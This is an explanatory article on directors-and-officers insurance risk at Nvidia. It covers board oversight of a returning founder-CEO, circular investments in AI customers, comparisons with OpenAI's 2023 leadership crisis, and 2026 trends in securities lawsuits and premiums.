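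The new officer will report to Huang and the board rather than to a committee, which will partly determine how useful the officer is. According to Reuters, Huang will also oversee two other new executives, one for security and one for intelligence and national security. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why. On 17 November, the board had the existing security and trade compliance teams report directly to the new committee. The new arrangement is hard to reconcile with that decision, because those teams may now have a boss who answers to Huang.

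Adrian Balfour of the advisory firm Envorso told Reuters that government support "raises the bar" for Nvidia. He thinks a company that people see as politically protected must show that its safeguards would work without that protection. One way would be to let only the independent directors dismiss the compliance chief or set that person's pay. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on 30 November that the board was not planning sweeping changes "at this time".

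### The case for founder control

Founders often know their companies better than anyone a board could hire, and they can pursue projects that take many years to pay off. Huang spent heavily on making Nvidia's gaming chips useful for general computing long before AI created a large market for them. Under a more cautious board or a chief executive worried about the next quarter, Nvidia might not have made that investment.

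Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, a finance professor, found in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) that an investor who bought equal amounts of large, founder-led American companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. The advantage fell to 4.4% after he accounted for differences in industry, company and chief executive. But such studies look at founders who kept their jobs, and bad founders are more likely to have lost theirs. An insurer also learns little from high average returns about how often founder-led companies face large claims.

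Lopez agrees that founder-led companies are not inherently risky. Nvidia also gives Huang less formal power than many technology companies give their founders. Each Nvidia share has one vote, Huang owns less than 5% of the company, and shareholders elect every director annually. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes, so other investors cannot replace the board without him. Huang's influence comes from his record and from investors' fear of losing him, so shareholders may not want to overrule him even though they can.

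Some founders have gone much further to limit lawsuits. The D&O Diary (2026) describes how SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas before its stock market listing in June. SpaceX adopted a Texas rule that requires a shareholder to own at least 3% of the company before bringing a derivative suit, and it requires many shareholder disputes to go to arbitration. If Nvidia had the same 3% rule, a shareholder would have needed about $94 billion of stock, at the early December share price of around $130, to bring a derivative suit against its directors. Rob Jennis's trust almost certainly could not have brought its suit.

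Rules like these may reduce the number of claims an insurer pays, but they also weaken a check on the founder's conduct. The move can also lead to a lawsuit. In August, Dropbox shareholders amended a derivative complaint alleging that the company had moved to Nevada to protect its management and controlling shareholder. The D&O Diary suggests that underwriters examine why a company wants to leave Delaware and who controls it.

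### Sam Altman's removal and return at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered them jobs. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return.

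The pressure at Nvidia came from shareholders selling their stock, and at OpenAI from staff who could move to Microsoft and continue much the same work. In both cases, replacing the chief executive threatened to destroy the company's value before a law firm could establish what he had done.

Three of the four OpenAI directors who had removed Altman left the board when he returned as chief executive, and two newcomers joined the one who stayed. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had investigated and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Nvidia kept its existing directors and restored Huang's board seat immediately, before its own inquiry was finished. If Nvidia's board had followed OpenAI's example, it would have had a better answer to Jennis's complaint, and Huang could still have returned to his job.

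OpenAI's 2023 reversal is a poor guide to the legal cost of Nvidia's. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so there was no daily share price from which thousands of investors could calculate losses. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to a charitable mission. Nvidia's directors had to consider a listed company and its shareholders. That made the fall in the share price a legitimate reason to reconsider Huang's departure, but it also gave more people grounds to sue.

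### How an investment in a customer can return as revenue

Canning is also concerned about AI companies investing in one another. A supplier can invest in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The D&O Diary calls this "circular financing" and uses Nvidia as its example.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a data centre company, which spends all the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia spends $2.5 billion making them, in line with its gross profit margin of about 75%. The customer later fails and its shares become worthless. The table ignores tax and other costs.

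| Step | Change in Nvidia's cash | Effect on Nvidia's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the customer's shares | –$10 billion | None |
| Nvidia makes the chips | –$2.5 billion | None until the sale |
| The customer buys the chips | +$10 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| The customer's shares become worthless | None | –$10 billion |
| Total | –$2.5 billion | –$2.5 billion |

After the third step, Nvidia has reported $10 billion in revenue and a healthy profit, although it has less cash than when it started. The investment is not an expense, so it does not reduce profit unless the shares lose value. If the customer succeeds, Nvidia has made a real sale and owns a stake in a growing company. The outcome depends on whether other people eventually pay enough for the computing power.

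In real deals, the customer may spend some of the money on buildings, electricity or a competitor's chips. It may also use Nvidia's investment to persuade banks to lend it more, which would let it buy more chips than Nvidia's money alone would cover.

American accounting rules allow a company to book revenue from a customer it has invested in if it expects the customer to be able to pay. The company must also consider whether the investment is partly a disguised discount. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for a customer's shares that were worth $8 billion, it might have to subtract the extra $2 billion from its revenue. The shares are easy to value if the customer is publicly traded, but much harder if it is private.

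### Nvidia's deals with its customers

Nvidia and its partners have announced several large deals of this kind:

| Date | Partner | What Nvidia agreed or planned to do | Link to chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CoreWeave | Buy unsold computing capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion | CoreWeave rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Invest up to $100 billion in stages | OpenAI planned to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
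| November 2025 | Anthropic | Invest up to $10 billion | Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips |
| January 2026 | CoreWeave | Buy $2 billion of shares | CoreWeave planned to build more data centres |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Invest $30 billion in a $110 billion funding round | OpenAI uses Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |

In the first CoreWeave deal, Nvidia promised to buy computing power that CoreWeave could not sell to others, rather than investing in the company. This reduces the risk that CoreWeave will build a data centre and fail to rent it out, which can reassure lenders and help CoreWeave order more chips. Nvidia may never have to pay, but if demand falls, it could have to buy computing power from CoreWeave while its own chip sales are falling.

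The money Nvidia invests in Anthropic returns to Nvidia less directly. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Microsoft had many other reasons to buy chips, so it would be wrong to attribute the full $30 billion to Nvidia's investment.

### Which disclosures investors could attack

Kistenmacher's complaint concerns Megaspeed and Huang's conduct, not these investments, and no public report links them to the SEC's accounting inquiry. A future suit over them would need a statement that was false or left out something important, so announcing an unwise investment would not be enough.

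Investors are most likely to target statements about demand. If Nvidia said independent demand was driving its growth while customers it had financed accounted for much of the increase, investors could call this a half-truth. The argument would resemble the one in *Ohman*, the suit over sales to cryptocurrency miners. To support it, investors would need figures on how much each financed customer bought, directly or through cloud companies.

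The announced size of a deal can also mislead investors. Nvidia's September 2025 agreement with OpenAI was a letter of intent, which did not bind Nvidia to invest the full $100 billion. Investors who remembered only that figure might have felt deceived when OpenAI announced a much smaller investment five months later. Nvidia has a good answer, because it warned in its November 2025 quarterly report that it might never sign a final agreement.

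Investors could also question how Nvidia values its stakes in private companies, or say that Nvidia played down the chance that it would have to honour its promise to CoreWeave. Both involve estimates about the future. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. *Omnicare* was about share offerings, but the Ninth Circuit has applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

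Customers also face risks. A cloud company might announce a large contract without disclosing that its supplier helped finance it, or that the buyer could not pay without raising more money. The D&O Diary cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the nine largest technology companies carry $3 trillion of AI debt off their balance sheets. Off-balance-sheet financing can be lawful, but it makes it harder for investors to judge how much a company owes. If the share price falls, they are more likely to claim that the company hid the danger.

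### Nvidia's defence of the deals

In November 2025, Nvidia sent analysts a memo rejecting comparisons with Enron and with suppliers that had lent customers money to buy their products. Nvidia said it did not depend on such financing to increase revenue, that its investments equalled a small share of its sales, and that the companies it had invested in got most of their money elsewhere. It has also said it does not require those companies to use its chips.

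Nvidia had a strong case when it wrote the memo. It had invested about $4.7 billion in the first nine months of its financial year, roughly 3% of its revenue in that period. The $30 billion for OpenAI the following February equaled about 14% of Nvidia's revenue for the year that had ended in January, but most of its sales still could not have come from its own money.

The usual historical comparison is Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent billions of dollars to young telecoms companies around 2000. Many failed, so Lucent lost the loans and future sales. Nvidia mostly buys shares, which carry no promise of repayment but can rise greatly in value. It also has far more cash than it would lose on any one of these deals, and its largest customers include some of the world's richest companies.

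Nvidia could also argue that the share price already reflected the risk, because investors have known about most of the deals since the day they were signed and the press has discussed the circular flow of money at length. That defence would not cover secret side agreements or false figures, but no public evidence suggests there were any.

Directors can protect themselves by recording why they approved an investment, as advisers quoted in Insurance Business' *If the AI ‘bubble’ deflates, could boards be on the hook?* recommend for major AI spending. For an investment in a customer, a useful record would cover how the board valued the shares, what the customer was likely to buy and who would pay the customer. It would also show that someone outside the sales team had checked the figures.

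### Why one shock could produce many claims

An insurer usually expects a loss at one company to have little effect on the chance of a loss at another. If its customers depend on one another, though, one event can lead to claims under many policies. Insurers call the total they could lose this way their accumulation.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has sold $10 million of cover to each of ten AI companies. Each has a 5% chance of using up its cover in a given year, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. If the risks are independent, it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of losing $40 million or more in a year. If either all ten companies use up their cover in a given year or none do, the average is still $5 million, but the insurer has a one in 20 chance of losing the full $100 million. Premiums that look adequate for each company could therefore leave the insurer badly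 exposed to all ten claiming at once.

Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose lenders refuse to refinance a large data centre operator. It cancels its chip orders, which reduces Nvidia's sales, and stops building capacity that an AI developer needs. The developer misses its revenue target, and Nvidia's stake in it loses value. Each company's investors then search its old statements for anything too optimistic. The D&O Diary warns that trouble anywhere in such a sequence "could have cascading economic effects".

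The actuaries Schwartzman and Herm (2025), in *AI litigation and its impact on D&O insurance*, also identify AI-specific issues that could produce losses across many policies at once. They say companies with AI in their main products face higher growth expectations and greater exposure to settlements.

Insurers saw something similar after the internet bubble burst, when investors sued more than 300 companies over how banks had sold the companies' shares to the public. The complaints made much the same allegations, even though the companies were in different businesses. The parties settled the combined litigation for $586 million in 2009.

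A crash alone is not fraud, and judges would dismiss many of the suits that followed one. But insurers would still have to pay for lawyers, often under dozens of policies at once. Settlements would draw on the same insurers, because a few large ones appear in many companies' towers.

Nvidia's policy would slightly reduce the effect, because it reportedly does not cover securities claims against the company. Most of its listed customers and partners probably have that cover. A fall in share prices that started at Nvidia could therefore cost insurers more through other companies' policies than through Nvidia's.

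### What underwriters can do

The easiest response for an underwriter is to ask better questions. It could ask who can dismiss the compliance chief, when the directors last discussed succession without the founder present, and how executives report personal conflicts of interest. To assess financial ties, it could ask what share of the applicant's sales goes to companies it has invested in, what guarantees it has given, and what would happen to it if its largest customer could not raise money.

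An underwriter's questions matter legally because a false answer may let the insurer contest cover later. Questions about a founder's relationships are more delicate. The underwriter can reasonably ask whether the company has a process for disclosing conflicts of interest, but has little reason to ask for details of private lives.

An insurer can also offer a lower limit. Cutting the cover in the hypothetical example from $10 million to $5 million per company would halve the insurer's worst loss, even if all ten companies failed together. Each company could fill the gap by adding another insurer to its tower, which would spread the same total risk across more insurers.

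Companies in trouble tend to need more cover. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists litigation history, share price volatility and the nature of the business among the factors that determine how much a company should buy, and says AI companies are facing a sharp rise in claims. A board may therefore want a higher limit just when its insurers want to reduce it.

Exclusions are more drastic. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for claims arising from the use of AI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by S&P Global. Those requests concern products such as chatbots and would not obviously affect a claim about export controls or a founder's honesty. But an exclusion for anything related to AI could remove most of a policy's value to Nvidia, because almost every important business decision there has some connection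 with AI.

The D&O Diary explains why insurers might want such wording. Shareholders of several technology companies, including Nvidia, have filed derivative suits alleging that managers knowingly used copyrighted material to develop AI. Directors-and-officers policies would not usually cover a copyright claim against the company, but they may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing the copying. An insurer can therefore end up paying for a risk it did not account for in the premium. The D&O Diary expects few insurers to succeed in imposing AI exclusions while competition is strong.

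Finally, insurers can charge more. They often compare prices by the cost per $1 million of cover, so a $10 million layer that costs $200,000 has a rate of $20,000. The rate is normally lower for higher layers, where insurers pay claims less often. If the chance of very large AI claims has risen, the top layers may be the most underpriced.

### AI lawsuits and insurance prices in 2026

Investors filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, up 30% on the previous six months, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Fifteen of them concerned AI, compared with 16 in all of 2025, so AI cases were on course to nearly double.

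The overall increase looks smaller over a longer period. CFO Dive (2026) reports that filings were only 6% higher than in the first half of 2025, and that the largest group of AI cases concerned AI development, followed by data centres and then hardware or infrastructure. Lawsuits therefore already involve several parts of the chain that connects Nvidia with its customers.

AI cases made up 13% of the main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of alleged investor losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). The loss figure measures the drop in a company's market value when the alleged truth came out, and is much larger than what investors usually recover. A few very large companies can account for most of it. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School attributed the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters"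 in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026).

Kistenmacher's suit could have the same effect on figures for the second half. Nvidia's fall on 12 November alone removed about $180 billion of market value. Researchers would first have to decide whether a suit about a customer, export controls and a chief executive's relationship counts as an AI case.

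Settlements also appear to be rising. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Gallagher* that the total value of securities settlements increased 48% in the first half of the year. Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues (2026) report in *Securities Class Action Trends* that the consulting firms Cornerstone and NERA both found increases in filings and settlement values. But Lucas (2026) wrote in *D&O's mixed signals* in September that filings and settlements were falling, though he warned against treating this as a sign of safety. He may have been comparing different periods, and the half-year reports are better evidence for 2026.

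Premiums, however, fell for several years after new insurers entered the market, and 70% of the clients in a survey by Woodruff Sawyer (2025) were still paying less at renewal in the first half of 2025. The ratings agency AM Best warned in March 2025 that premiums might have fallen "too far, too quickly" (Leader's Edge, 2025).

In April, PropertyCasualty360 (2026) expected listed companies with good risk profiles to pay up to 5% less for their primary layer, and riskier companies to pay the same or slightly more. By June, it described a stable market in which insurers examined high-risk companies more closely. The D&O Diary's September review also found prices nearly flat, and described a sharp increase as unlikely because insurers were still profitable and had plenty of cover to sell.

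An insurer can be profitable now and still have charged too little, because claims take years to settle. Investors sued Nvidia over cryptocurrency in 2018 and signed a settlement in 2026, so an insurer that had covered such a claim would have set its price eight years before it knew the cost. Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact Specialty raised this problem in an interview on 3 December (Snape, 2026, *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?*). The article reports that brokers face tougher questions about governance while insurers assess costs that may not emerge for years.

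Low prices may already affect how insurers handle claims. Rik Goyton of CAC says in Insurance Business' *D&O in the AI era* that insurers are taking longer over claims and hiring outside lawyers more often, particularly in the middle and upper layers of a tower. This could matter to Nvidia's directors because such layers make up most of a $950 million tower. Many insurers would have to agree to a settlement large enough to reach them.

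### Whether the Nvidia events have changed insurance

No public evidence yet links a change in prices, limits or exclusions to the events at Nvidia. The market reviews and half-year figures all predate Huang's resignation. Canning and Kefauver spoke after it, but both articles are about the questions that insurers and brokers should ask, and Kefauver discusses AI lawsuits in general.

The first useful figures on any effect should come in 2027, because companies usually renew this insurance once a year, many of them on 1 January. Even then, it will be hard to separate Nvidia's influence from the rise in AI lawsuits that began before November. The clearest sign would be a difference in price or terms between founder-led AI companies and similar companies with other chief executives.
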